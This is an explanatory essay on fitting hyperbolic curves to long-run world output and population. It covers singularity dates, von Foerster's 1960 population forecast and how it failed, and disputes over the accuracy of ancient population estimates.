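# Extrapolating hyperbolic growth: when the long-run trend can be trusted and when a phase change breaks it

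## Hyperbolic growth, the outside view and phase changes

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, puts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each in 1990 dollars, and at about $74 trillion in 2019. That is a little over fifteen doublings in twelve thousand years. The earliest probably took millennia each, while the latest took 19 years. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so for most of this time output grew mainly because population grew.

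Extending this record into the future requires deciding what kind of curve it is. The candidate curves imply very different futures, but for long stretches they can look much the same to the people living through them.

### Three shapes of growth

Suppose output starts at 100 and doubles in 20 years. If growth is exponential, it continues at a constant percentage rate, here about 3.5% a year, and every later doubling also takes 20 years.

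Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, doubling output doubles the growth rate, so if the first doubling takes 20 years, the next ones take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. These times add up to 40 years, so infinitely many doublings fit before year 40, when the curve reaches infinity. That date is called the curve's singularity date.

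The remaining candidate is a sequence of growth phases. For example, the doubling time might stay at 20 years for a long time, drop quickly to 2 years in a phase change, and then stay there. This economy never reaches infinity, but it grows about a thousandfold in the 20 years after the drop.

The table gives the year in which each economy reaches a given output, with the phase change at year 40.

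| Output | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth phases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 400 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 800 | 60 | 35 | 42 |
| 1,600 | 80 | 37.5 | 44 |

A historian with one figure per doubling could not tell the three economies apart at year 20. With annual figures, the historian could identify the hyperbolic economy, because its growth rate rises from 2.5% to 5% over those 20 years while the other two grow at a constant 3.5%. But the exponential economy and the one with phases have identical histories until year 40, so no data could distinguish them before then.

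The real doubling times fit none of these patterns neatly. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that relies on estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, lists them from the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, the last ending in 1975. Growth then slowed. The doubling that ended in 1995 took 20 years, and the next took more than 20. The post's best guess is still that acceleration will resume, with doublings of 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though with little confidence about whether the run starts in 2025, 2045 or 2075. A reader objected in the comments that the world's growth rate had fallen from around 6% in 1965 to around 3.5% while the economy doubled three times, which seemed unprecedented, and that the growth rate may already have peaked.

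### The hyperbolic law

The equation behind the shrinking doubling times is short. Write y for the level of output (or population) and t for time. Then

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where s is a constant that sets the pace and B is the scale exponent. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate:

g = s·y^B

If B is 0, the growth rate stays at s whatever the size of the economy, so growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the economy doubles its growth rate, as in the example above. If B is 0.5, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 41%. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic.

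Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, explains what a B above 0 assumes about the world. He follows Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who used this law in 1960 to calculate that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Two separate populations that each grow at 3% a year also grow at 3% when counted together, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. Under the hyperbolic law, joining two equal economies into one makes both grow faster. This requires something to pass between people, and the usual candidate is ideas, which one person can copy without depriving another.

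For B above 0 the equation has the solution

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

where T is the singularity date. As t approaches T, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and the negative exponent sends y to infinity. Putting this solution back into the formula for the growth rate gives g = 1/(B(T − t)), and so

T − t = 1/(B·g)

The time left until the singularity date is one divided by the product of the scale exponent and the current growth rate. The constant s cancels out, so a forecaster needs only those two numbers.

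If an economy grows at 4% a year and B = 0.5, the time left is 1/(0.5 × 0.04), or 50 years. The first doubling takes about 15 years, the second about 10 and the third about 7. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years.

Such a date is sensitive to both inputs. Lowering B from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the 50 years to 62.5, and halving the growth rate instead raises them to 100. The growth rate g also has to be the rate on the fitted curve. If actual growth has recently fallen below the curve, the observed rate gives a later date than the curve does, and the gap between the two dates is a sign of a problem with the fit.

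Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. One reason Roodman gives is that the equation treats innovation as a flow of infinitely small steps that spread around the globe instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. Such delays rule out infinite output but not enormous growth. The law also implies growth rates for the years before the singularity date, T, and these are easier to test. With B = 0.5, growth should reach 20% a year ten years before T. If the world economy is still growing at 3% a year by then, it has left the curve.

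Acceleration alone does not produce a singularity date. Roodman points to a model that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which population and technology follow double exponentials. Their growth rates can rise without limit, but their levels stay finite at every date. So evidence that growth has sped up does not necessarily support the stronger claim that it is hyperbolic.

### Inside and outside views

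Why would anyone take a curve seriously when it ends in an impossibility? The usual defense comes from the psychology of forecasting.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information. Singular information describes the case at hand. For a forecast of a new novel's sales, it includes the author, style and plot. Distributional information describes how similar cases turned out, such as how well other novels sold. They argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty, and called this habit the "internal approach". The "external approach" treats the problem as one of many and starts from a reference class, a set of past cases with known outcomes. Psychologists now call these the inside view and the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attributed overoptimistic forecasts to the inside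 view and to decision makers' strong tendency to regard their own problem as unique.

The standard example comes from Daniel Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s he led a team in Israel that was writing a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down an estimate of how long the rest would take, and the answers ranged from a year and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average, yet his own estimate a few minutes earlier had been as optimistic as everyone else's. It took eight more years to finish the book, which nobody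 ever used.

This is a good story but weak evidence. Kahneman himself calls the accuracy of the outside view in this instance "surely a fluke". In his technical paper, Roodman credits Kahneman and Tversky with finding that adding an outside view improves accuracy, but in their 1977 report they describe their procedures only as feasible suggestions that had not yet been systematically evaluated.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) offers later support for the outside view. It reports an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to outperform 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and rated their expected performance 20% lower. The paper also reports that conventional forecasts of construction costs were off by an average of 44.7% for rail projects and 20.4% for roads. Flyvbjerg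 is an advocate who developed the method for Britain's Department for Transport, and the cost figures are better evidence that the inside view fails than that the outside view succeeds. Still, the case for the outside view looks solid for projects with many finished precedents, though world economic growth is a rather different sort of problem.

An outside view can be combined with an inside view. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the specific estimate toward the average of the reference class, and moving it further the less predictable the outcome is. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The expert thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair 80% of the time, which gives a predictability score of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). He should therefore keep 60% of the distance between his estimate and the average. The corrected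 forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

Applying this to GWP raises a difficulty that the 1977 report already acknowledged. For some questions, such as when researchers will find a cure for leukemia, there is little or no distributional information, and the expert has only the particulars. GWP poses the same problem because world history has happened only once. Roodman gets around this by breaking that history into many observations. He estimates how the growth rate has tended to change at each level of GWP and uses that as the base rate. This is reasonable, and Kahneman and Tversky recommended something similar when they advised planners to compare percentage cost overruns across projects with very different absolute costs. But successive stretches of a single history are not independent cases in the way that forty textbook projects are, and forecasters disagree about which stretches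 belong in the reference class.

In project planning, the outside view gives the sober forecast, and Flyvbjerg concedes that it may miss unprecedented outcomes. But when applied to GWP, the outside view gives the extreme forecast, because the past pattern it extends is accelerating growth, while the inside view predicts that growth will continue much as it is now.

### What a phase change is

In physics, a phase change is a change in the state of matter, as when water freezes or boils. When a pan of water is heated over a steady flame, its temperature climbs fairly evenly from 20°C to 90°C. At sea level, it then stays at 100°C from when the water boils until it has boiled away, whereas a straight line through the readings up to 90°C would reach 110°C a few minutes later. The line fits those readings well, and an observer who had never seen water boil could not have used them to foresee the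 change.

Writers on growth have borrowed the term "phase change" for a comparatively fast shift from one law or rate of growth to another, after which a curve fitted to earlier data no longer holds. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson models world history as three modes of growth, hunting, farming and industry, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. On this account, the agricultural and industrial revolutions were phase changes.

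The analogy with phase changes in physics is loose. Physicists can boil water repeatedly and know the temperature at which it boils, but each economic transition happened only once, and nobody has established a threshold that triggered it. A shift from accelerating to steady growth would count as a phase change as much as a jump to a faster rate would.

Roodman quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who argue that singularities do not occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", much like a phase transition in physics. If they are right, the singularity date T is roughly when the hyperbolic law stops working. Faster growth, stagnation or collapse could follow.

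### Two records in conflict

Growth has accelerated over the past ten thousand years, but mostly not over the last century or so. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Roodman did his work, describes growth as roughly constant since about 1900, and output per person in the United States has risen at an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Given this record, slowing population growth, and the fact that poorer countries can catch up with richer ones only once, Roodman considers it reasonable, on an inside view, to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less. By contrast, his hyperbolic model, fitted to the long record, gives a median singularity date of 2047, when growth at 2.5% a year would have doubled the world economy from its 2019 size.

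Steady recent growth could equally be a pause in a much longer acceleration or the result of a phase change that ended the acceleration for good. There may never have been a hyperbolic trend at all. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a review of several datasets on premodern growth, reports very little empirical support for one and treats a single transition around the Industrial Revolution as at least as consistent with the evidence. If growth does come in phases, the present one may end too, and two centuries of steady American growth would then be no better a guide to what follows than the farming era was to the age of industry.

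## The 1960 population forecast and how it failed

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, published the best-known hyperbolic forecast in *Science* in November 1960 with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They forecast population rather than output, and their curve's singularity date was Friday 13 November 2026. That date passed with a little over eight billion people alive, making this a rare case in which one can compare a hyperbolic curve with everything that happened up to its singularity date.

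### Why more people might mean faster growth

The three began with a population in paradise, where food is unlimited and nothing in the environment kills anyone. Births then exceed deaths by a constant percentage of the population, so growth is exponential. Biologists usually adapt this to the real world by letting the growth rate fall as numbers rise, because animals compete for food and space. This produces the S-shaped logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling and describes fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

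Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that creatures that cannot communicate are rivals in something close to a zero-sum game, whereas people can communicate and so form coalitions. In the extreme case, the whole population acts as a single player against nature. A bigger coalition is better at removing hazards and raising living standards, so the growth rate should rise with population. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, draws the same contrast between people and bacteria, which double every few hours in ideal conditions but cannot think.

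The mechanism is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence for it. Its case rests on how well the resulting curve fits.

### The formula and the birthday

With N for population, the authors wrote the hyperbolic curve as N = K/(T − t)^k. They estimated its three constants by least squares from 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ almost to 1960:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

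The scale exponent B is 1/k, or about 1.01. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The .87 in 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke and notes that the 1960 paper gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, from mid-2021 to mid-2032. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his coauthors first chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the other two constants to it, since estimating all three together would have been hard with a slide rule. If so, the stated margin may be too narrow.

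Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. He wanted a control mechanism, which he called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) complains that a new retrospective in *Science* by Birchenall overlooks how tongue-in-cheek von Foerster's paper was.

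The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast conditional: population will approach infinity if it grows as it has in the last two millennia. The authors said that stopping the growth would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. It is now slightly below half, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Growth did not continue as before, so one can fairly say that the authors were not wrong.

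This defends the authors but doesn't help anyone who wants to forecast with such a curve, because a forecaster needs to know whether the condition will hold. The paper also claimed outright that, given the formula and the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Forecasters in 1960 could supposedly predict it to within about 10 years, since they had to extrapolate only 4% beyond the last observation.

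That 4% is misleading because it measures calendar time, which is the wrong unit for a hyperbolic curve. The fitted curve doubles a little under five times between the year 1 and 1958, then infinitely many times between 1958 and the singularity date. Measured in doublings, the forecast extended much further than the history it was fitted to.

### Thirty good years

The table compares the formula's value at the start of each year with the actual population. The actual figures up to 2010 are averages of published estimates compiled in *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014). The 2023 figure is from the World Bank and is the latest one used in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). The 1975 and 2020 figures are interpolated between the nearest values in these sources.

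| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 9% above |
| 1975 | 3.59 | about 4.0 | 12% above |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.28 | 5% above |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.02 | 13% below |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.86 | 37% below |
| 2020 | 26.6 | about 7.8 | 71% below |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.06 | 83% below |

For three decades, the population was larger than the formula predicted. IBTimes UK says the formula beat many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. It may have, but its error after fifteen years was 12%, which is not especially small, though most of that gap already existed in 1960. Willms, in the talk abstract *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still above the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. IBTimes UK says it fell below the forecast starting in about 1993.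 The two accounts differ by at most a year, and the figures in the table also show population dropping below the forecast at about that time.

But the break was visible earlier in growth rates than in the headcount. World population growth peaked in 1968 at about 2.1% a year. The formula implies a growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which was 1.7% in 1968, so the world was then growing faster than the curve. The formula's rate did not reach 2.1% until the end of 1979, when actual growth was already past its peak.

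Decade averages calculated from Taagepera's population figures show the same thing with less noise. In the 1960s population grew at 1.9% a year, against 1.6% on the curve. In the 1970s both rates were 1.9%. In the 1980s actual growth fell to 1.7% while the curve rose to 2.4%, and in the 1990s the rates were 1.3% and 3.1%. A careful observer might have begun to doubt the curve during the 1970s, when the growth rate had stopped rising, and should have been fairly confident by the end of the 1980s that it had failed. Total population took longer to fall below the curve because fast growth in the 1950s and 1960s had put it ahead, and the slower growth that followed took years to erase that lead.

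The titles of two follow-ups in *Science* show how easy this was to miss. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists James Serrin's *Is Doomsday on Target?* from 1975 and his own *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule* from 1987. In 1987 population was still about 8% above the curve, but it was growing at under 2% a year, and the curve required 2.5%. About six years later, population fell below the curve for good.

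### What the critics saw

*Science* printed several letters about the paper in 1961, and its authors published another piece in 1962 on "projections" versus "forecasts" in population studies. Umpleby later described the dispute as a scientific revolution in demography. In his account, demographers explained population growth through fertility and mortality, while natural scientists emphasized that people can communicate and so increase their resources.

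One objection, as IBTimes UK summarizes it, was that the model did not fully account for practical limits on how fast a population can increase. This objection seems decisive, and anyone could have checked it in 1960 using the formula, which predicts growth of 10% a year at the start of 2017. Even if nobody died, that would require one birth a year for every ten people alive. If about a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, each woman in that group would need to have a baby every two and a half years. By the end of 2021, the predicted growth rate is 20%, and each would need to have a baby every fifteen months.

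So the formula was certain to fail some years before its singularity date, whatever happened to food supplies or technology. Growth actually left the curve when it was still around 2% a year, because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. The biological limit does not explain this, since the world had already sustained that rate.

### Was there one hyperbola to begin with?

Taagepera dates the break much earlier than the 1980s. He fitted the same kind of curve to population estimates from the year 400 to 1900 only, and got

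N = 34.3 × 10^9 / (1980 − t)^0.70

This matches most of those fifteen centuries to within 5%, except during growth spurts around 1200–1300 and 1850 and during the Black Death. But it gives 3.2 billion people for 1950, when there were 2.5 billion, and 4.2 billion for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion. He thinks growth began to depart mildly from the hyperbolic trend soon after 1900. Researchers who fitted curves between 1958 and 1979 included the slower decades in their data, which moved their singularity dates later, to between 2005 and 2027.

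The year 1900 should not be taken too literally, because Taagepera chose both ends of his data range with hindsight. He started in 400 because population had not grown over the previous four centuries. Still, his comparison suggests a check for any hyperbolic fit. If the estimated singularity date keeps moving later as new data come in, growth is probably slower than the fitted law implies.

Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola with modern data and found a singularity date of 2030, close to von Foerster's. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time, which makes departures from the hyperbola easy to see because a hyperbola with B = 1 becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity date. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, but after 2000 they curve above it.

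He also finds that this hyperbola fits the data only after about 1700. Before that, population followed a much slower curve, which would not have reached infinity until the year 3130. He attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If he is right, the fit over two millennia combined two different growth patterns, and the 1960 forecast really rested on about 250 years of data.

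The 1960 formula also fits later estimates of past population less well than it fit the estimates available in 1960. For the year 1 it gives 95 million people, while the average of the estimates Taagepera collected is 214 million.

### Curves that bend before infinity

Several researchers have tried to save the hyperbola by adding a term that takes over near the singularity date. Taagepera calls his version "tamed quasi-hyperbolic" growth:

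N = 3.83 × 10^9 / [ln(1.28 + e^((1980 − t)/22.9))]^0.70

Long before 1980, the exponential term is so large that the 1.28 is negligible. The logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves (1980 − t)/22.9, so the formula becomes the hyperbola Taagepera fitted to the years before 1900. Long after 1980, the exponential term approaches zero, only the logarithm of 1.28 remains, and population levels off at 10.2 billion. The 22.9 years describe how quickly growth responds to the approaching ceiling. He notes that this is close to the time a child takes to reach adulthood and need a full share of resources.

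His data ended in 2010, so we can test his formula on later years. For 2023 it gives 7.8 billion, about 3% below the actual figure. That is a decent result, but thirteen years is a short test for a curve that describes sixteen centuries.

Yakovenko bends the curve differently. In its simplest form, his formula is

N = 2.63 × 10^11 / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The 32² keeps the denominator above zero, so instead of reaching infinity, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He argues that a population's characteristic growth time cannot shrink much below a human lifespan, so the acceleration had to stop about now. In its 2024 central projection, the United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s.

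There is good reason to distrust the predicted decline, because it comes from Yakovenko's choice of function. His formula is symmetrical around 2030, so it must follow any rise before that date with a matching fall. He had data on the slowdown but none on a decline. Taagepera's formula and Yakovenko's both fit the past three centuries well, but for 2062 Taagepera's gives 9.6 billion people, almost four billion more than Yakovenko's. Once growth has left a hyperbola, the old data evidently provide little guidance on whether the population will level off or fall.

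### From people to output

The margin of 5.5 years on the forecast date is probably the most useful part of the story for forecasters today. It measures how precisely the data determine the date if the law continues to hold, but it does not account for the possibility that the law stops holding, which is what happened. A longer record or a tighter fit would have narrowed the margin without making that failure any less likely.

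The failure of the population curve does not directly refute hyperbolic forecasts of output, because output is population multiplied by output per person, and no limit on births applies to output per person. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while population fell far below the 1960 curve. Population grew by little more than a quarter over that time, so most of the doubling came from higher output per person.

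But the two forecasts are not independent. A curve fitted to ten thousand years of GWP is mostly fitted to population for the years before about 1800. Anyone who extends it needs a reason to think that growth in output per person can make up for the lost population growth.

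## What data on ten thousand years of growth can support

Nobody counted the world's people in 10,000 BCE or recorded what they produced. Roodman (2020) admits, in an earlier version of his technical paper, that calling GWP "observed" over millennia stretches the truth. Fitting a hyperbolic curve to the long record still requires estimates of early population or output, because the contrast between slow ancient growth and fast modern growth determines the curve's shape. Some conclusions hold even if the early figures are far off, while others depend on a single estimate.

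### Where $1.6 billion comes from

Roodman's figure for GWP in 10,000 BCE is the product of two guesses: 4 million people and $400 a year each.

The 4 million comes from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combined their estimates with United Nations figures for recent decades. For the years before 10,000 BCE, it used a coarse series that Edward Deevey published in *Scientific American* in 1960. Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) then multiplied Kremer's population series by income per person to get GWP.

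For the years after 1820, De Long used income estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. Until the Second World War, each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long used this relationship to infer earlier incomes from population growth. His incomes before 1820 are therefore derived from population estimates and add no independent evidence that the economy was accelerating. He also published a version in which income stays at $115 until 1500.

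De Long also adjusts for new goods. He estimates that about three-quarters of modern spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplies the growth of income per person since then by four. He calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Because he fixes incomes at their 1990 level, the adjustment lowers his estimates of past incomes. His estimate for 10,000 BCE falls from $344 per person a year to $93.

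De Long's three incomes, multiplied by 4 million people, give a GWP of $0.37 billion, $0.46 billion or $1.38 billion. Kremer mentions that some estimates put the population at 10 million. At $400 per person, that would give a GWP of $4 billion, about eleven times the lowest figure.

The choice of income matters less for early growth than this range suggests. If income per person stayed roughly constant until 1500, raising the estimate from $93 to $400 multiplies every early figure by the same factor and doesn't change the growth rates. Estimated growth before 1500 therefore depends almost entirely on the population estimates.

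### How McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps

Kremer describes the estimates for dates after 200 BCE as sums of regional figures, based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. He says the earlier ones rest on archaeology and anthropology. But Ben Garfinkel writes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that, as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

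The economic historian Timothy Guinnane gives the fullest criticism in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021). He grants that McEvedy and Jones were candid, quoting them as saying, "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They say there are almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages, but they still give German populations for earlier dates. For Burma they cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, but their figures go back to 400 BCE.

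One way to fill such gaps is to start from the first reliable census and work backwards, subtracting births and adding deaths and departures. This can work well, but McEvedy and Jones seldom had the necessary records. Guinnane infers from their suspiciously regular figures that they often chose a round number for growth instead. For example, their estimates for England rise by exactly 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century.

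They also copied growth rates between countries they thought similar. About 35% of their countries have the same growth figure for the years 1 to 1000, and Afghanistan has half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. Elsewhere they seem to have judged how many people a given kind of economy could support. Their population figures are a poor proxy for output because they already depend on assumptions about the economy.

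Guinnane mainly criticizes economists who run regressions on the country figures, but errors in those figures can also distort a world total. They cancel only if they are independent. Where McEvedy and Jones copied a wrong growth rate from one country to its neighbors, the errors add up.

Agreement among later sources is weak evidence that they are accurate. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) identifies only De Long's and Maddison's datasets as serious candidates for long-run world output. De Long uses Kremer's population figures. Maddison, whose series begins in the year 1, used McEvedy and Jones extensively for the years before 1500 and, by Guinnane's count, changed only 23% of their figures for the year 1000. Comparing the two datasets for those centuries therefore largely means comparing McEvedy and Jones with themselves.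 De Long similarly finds that population estimates in general are quite close together, but says their similarity does not show that they are correct.

Estimates of early world population disagree about both its size and when it grew fastest. For 4000 BCE, Deevey gives 86.5 million people, while McEvedy and Jones give 7 million. In Deevey's series, population grows quickly in the early millennia of farming, at 0.070% a year from 8000 to 4000 BCE, and then slows to 0.011% a year until the year 1. In McEvedy and Jones's series, it grows at only 0.005% a year until 5000 BCE and then averages 0.071% until the year 1.

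### One estimate decides the trend before 1500

McEvedy and Jones put the world population in the year 1 at 170 million. They defended this partly on the grounds that a figure 100 million below the one for the year 1000 fit better on the exponentially rising curve they believed everyone accepted. Guinnane cites other demographic historians who call this reasoning dangerously circular.

Kremer pointed out that random errors in the data would work against his theory that larger populations grow faster. If an estimate is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. He added that if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps with exponential curves, this would also bias the data toward a constant growth rate rather than an accelerating one.

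Neither defense works if the estimate for the year 1 is too low. Such an error understates growth before that date and overstates it afterwards, which looks like acceleration. The table below changes only the estimate for the year 1 and keeps Kremer's populations of 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 425 million in 1500. Kremer reprints the rival estimates by Deevey, Colin Clark and John Durand. Clark's is for the year 14, and Durand's is the midpoint of a range.

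| Source of the estimate | Population in the year 1 (millions) | Yearly growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deevey | 133 | 0.035% | 0.078% |
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Average collected by Taagepera | 214 | 0.040% | 0.046% |
| Clark | 256 | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| Durand | 300 | 0.043% | 0.023% |

The two growth rates are equal if 231 million people were alive in the year 1, only 36% more than McEvedy and Jones estimated. If Clark's or Durand's estimate is right, growth slowed. Between the years 1 and 1000, population rises by 56% in McEvedy and Jones's figures, but by a sixth in Maddison's revised figures, as the OECD summarizes them.

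### Garfinkel's regression

Garfinkel tested whether growth had been accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, as a hyperbolic law implies, or jumped around that time. Using data like Kremer's from 10,000 BCE to 1700, he fitted the law g = s·P^B, where g is the growth rate and P is population. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so he could not rule out exponential growth. When he started in 10,000 BCE and added one data point at a time, B did not become significantly greater than zero until about 1750.

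Garfinkel leaves out the modern data, though they are far better, because they would produce a positive B whether the growth rate had risen gradually or suddenly. If population had been constant before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year, a regression on the whole period would still give a B well above zero.

This is a fair point, but Garfinkel's interval is very wide. Population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1700. With B at 0.5, the growth rate would have risen twelvefold, and with B at −0.2 it would have fallen by almost two-thirds. The regression fails to find acceleration mainly because it is too imprecise to detect much of anything. Garfinkel puts little weight on the result, since he regards many of the data points as close to armchair guesses.

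Kremer had reached the opposite conclusion from much the same data. His series started a million years ago, and he gave longer intervals more weight because random shocks average out over them. In his analysis, population was a significant predictor of its own growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE.

Garfinkel also tried weighting the intervals by length, and B was then significantly above zero for most of the record. But this was mostly due to the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, and without it the effect again disappeared until roughly the Industrial Revolution. That interval covers 43% of the years up to 1700, and its low growth rate is based on two guesses, 4 million people at the start and 5 million at the end.

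### The radiocarbon evidence

Garfinkel also looked for evidence independent of McEvedy and Jones. Archaeologists use radiocarbon to date charcoal, human bones and other remains, and then count how many come from each period. They treat a higher count as evidence of a larger population, after correcting for the loss of older deposits.

He relied on published graphs for particular regions and did no formal statistical analysis of his own. Most of the graphs show a short, steep rise in population, in many cases followed by flat or falling numbers. The researchers often attribute the rise to the start of intensive farming in the region. Growth averaged over the few thousand years around such a rise was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. If this is right, earlier farming societies had grown about as fast as those in the centuries before industry. Roodman calls this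 his favorite part of the essay because it suggests that the agricultural revolution was really a set of separate accelerations in different places.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel in the comments, does not trust the method for this purpose. People who take up farming also change how they live and what objects they leave behind, so a jump in remains need not mean a similar jump in population. He had also fitted various random growth models and found that a process with no breaks often produces histories that look like two separate curves joined together. It is also unclear whether "intensive agriculture" began at a definite moment, and if researchers date it by when population took off, it can't explain the takeoff.

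Garfinkel accepted much of this. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for choosing between the two accounts, though he said he had not examined the sceptical papers closely. He also largely stopped relying on genetic evidence after another commenter explained that the "effective population size" geneticists estimate can fall while the actual population grows.

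Even accurate regional data might not settle the matter. If growth jumped at different dates in different regions, the jumps could add up to a fairly smooth curve for the world.

### Running the growth rate backwards

Christiano agreed that the estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two, and that an error that large would invalidate any inference about growth rates before 1500. But he thought Garfinkel's regression was a poor test because it is so sensitive to noise between neighboring data points. He preferred to compare growth over two long periods.

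Christiano's calculation starts from fivefold growth between the years 0 and 1700. Suppose growth had been equally fast since 10,000 BCE. Those 10,000 years contain 10,000/1,700, or about 5.9, periods of 1,700 years, so the total growth would be

5^5.9 ≈ 13,000

If the population had grown as fast before the year 1 as it did afterward, the 170 million people alive in that year would imply only about 13,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BCE. No reasonable error in the data could explain so low a figure, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period.

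Fivefold is close to the increase in De Long's GWP series. Population in Kremer's series rose only 3.6-fold by 1700, which implies about 1,800-fold growth in the earlier period and a starting population of only 92,000, which is still far too low.

The result changes a great deal if the comparison ends in 1500, which Christiano says it should when the alternative is two separate revolutions. He supposes that growth from the year 0 to 1500 was only twofold, because the estimate for the year 0 was too low. Running that rate backwards gives

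2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

He offers this as a concession and calls 100-fold growth much more plausible. Growth of 100-fold would mean that the population rose from about 2.1 million in 10,000 BCE to about 210 million in the year 1. The earlier figure is half the usual guess, and nobody can rule out an error of that size.

The 13,000 figure therefore depends mostly on the two centuries after 1500. Population grew about 0.18% a year in that period, three times its average rate since the year 1, according to McEvedy and Jones's figures. Garfinkel thinks much of this surge came from American crops such as potatoes and maize, which let farmers in Europe and China feed more people. He considers that a fluke, though he grants that one could also see it as a result of technological progress. The calculation is good evidence that growth was unusually fast by 1700, but it can't show that growth had been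 speeding up for ten thousand years.

The claim that population growth accelerated over the whole record is much safer. Even if the estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, growth from then to the year 1 averaged only between 0.014% and 0.061% a year. Growth was about 0.39% a year in the eighteenth century and about 2% in the 1960s.

Garfinkel and Christiano disagree about what to infer from the centuries without reliable data. Garfinkel leans towards a phase change, partly because most of the economic historians he has read describe one. Christiano considers continuous but noisy acceleration the simpler assumption, and says that discarding the unreliable data mostly leaves people with their earlier beliefs.

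### Testing B = 1 or B above 0

Roodman raised a different objection, to Garfinkel's definition of the hyperbolic hypothesis as a growth rate proportional to the size of the economy (B = 1). Kremer and von Foerster had both found B to be roughly 1 for population. But any B above 0 produces a singularity date, and Roodman's estimate for GWP is about 0.55. Evidence against B = 1 therefore does little to show whether history points to a singularity.

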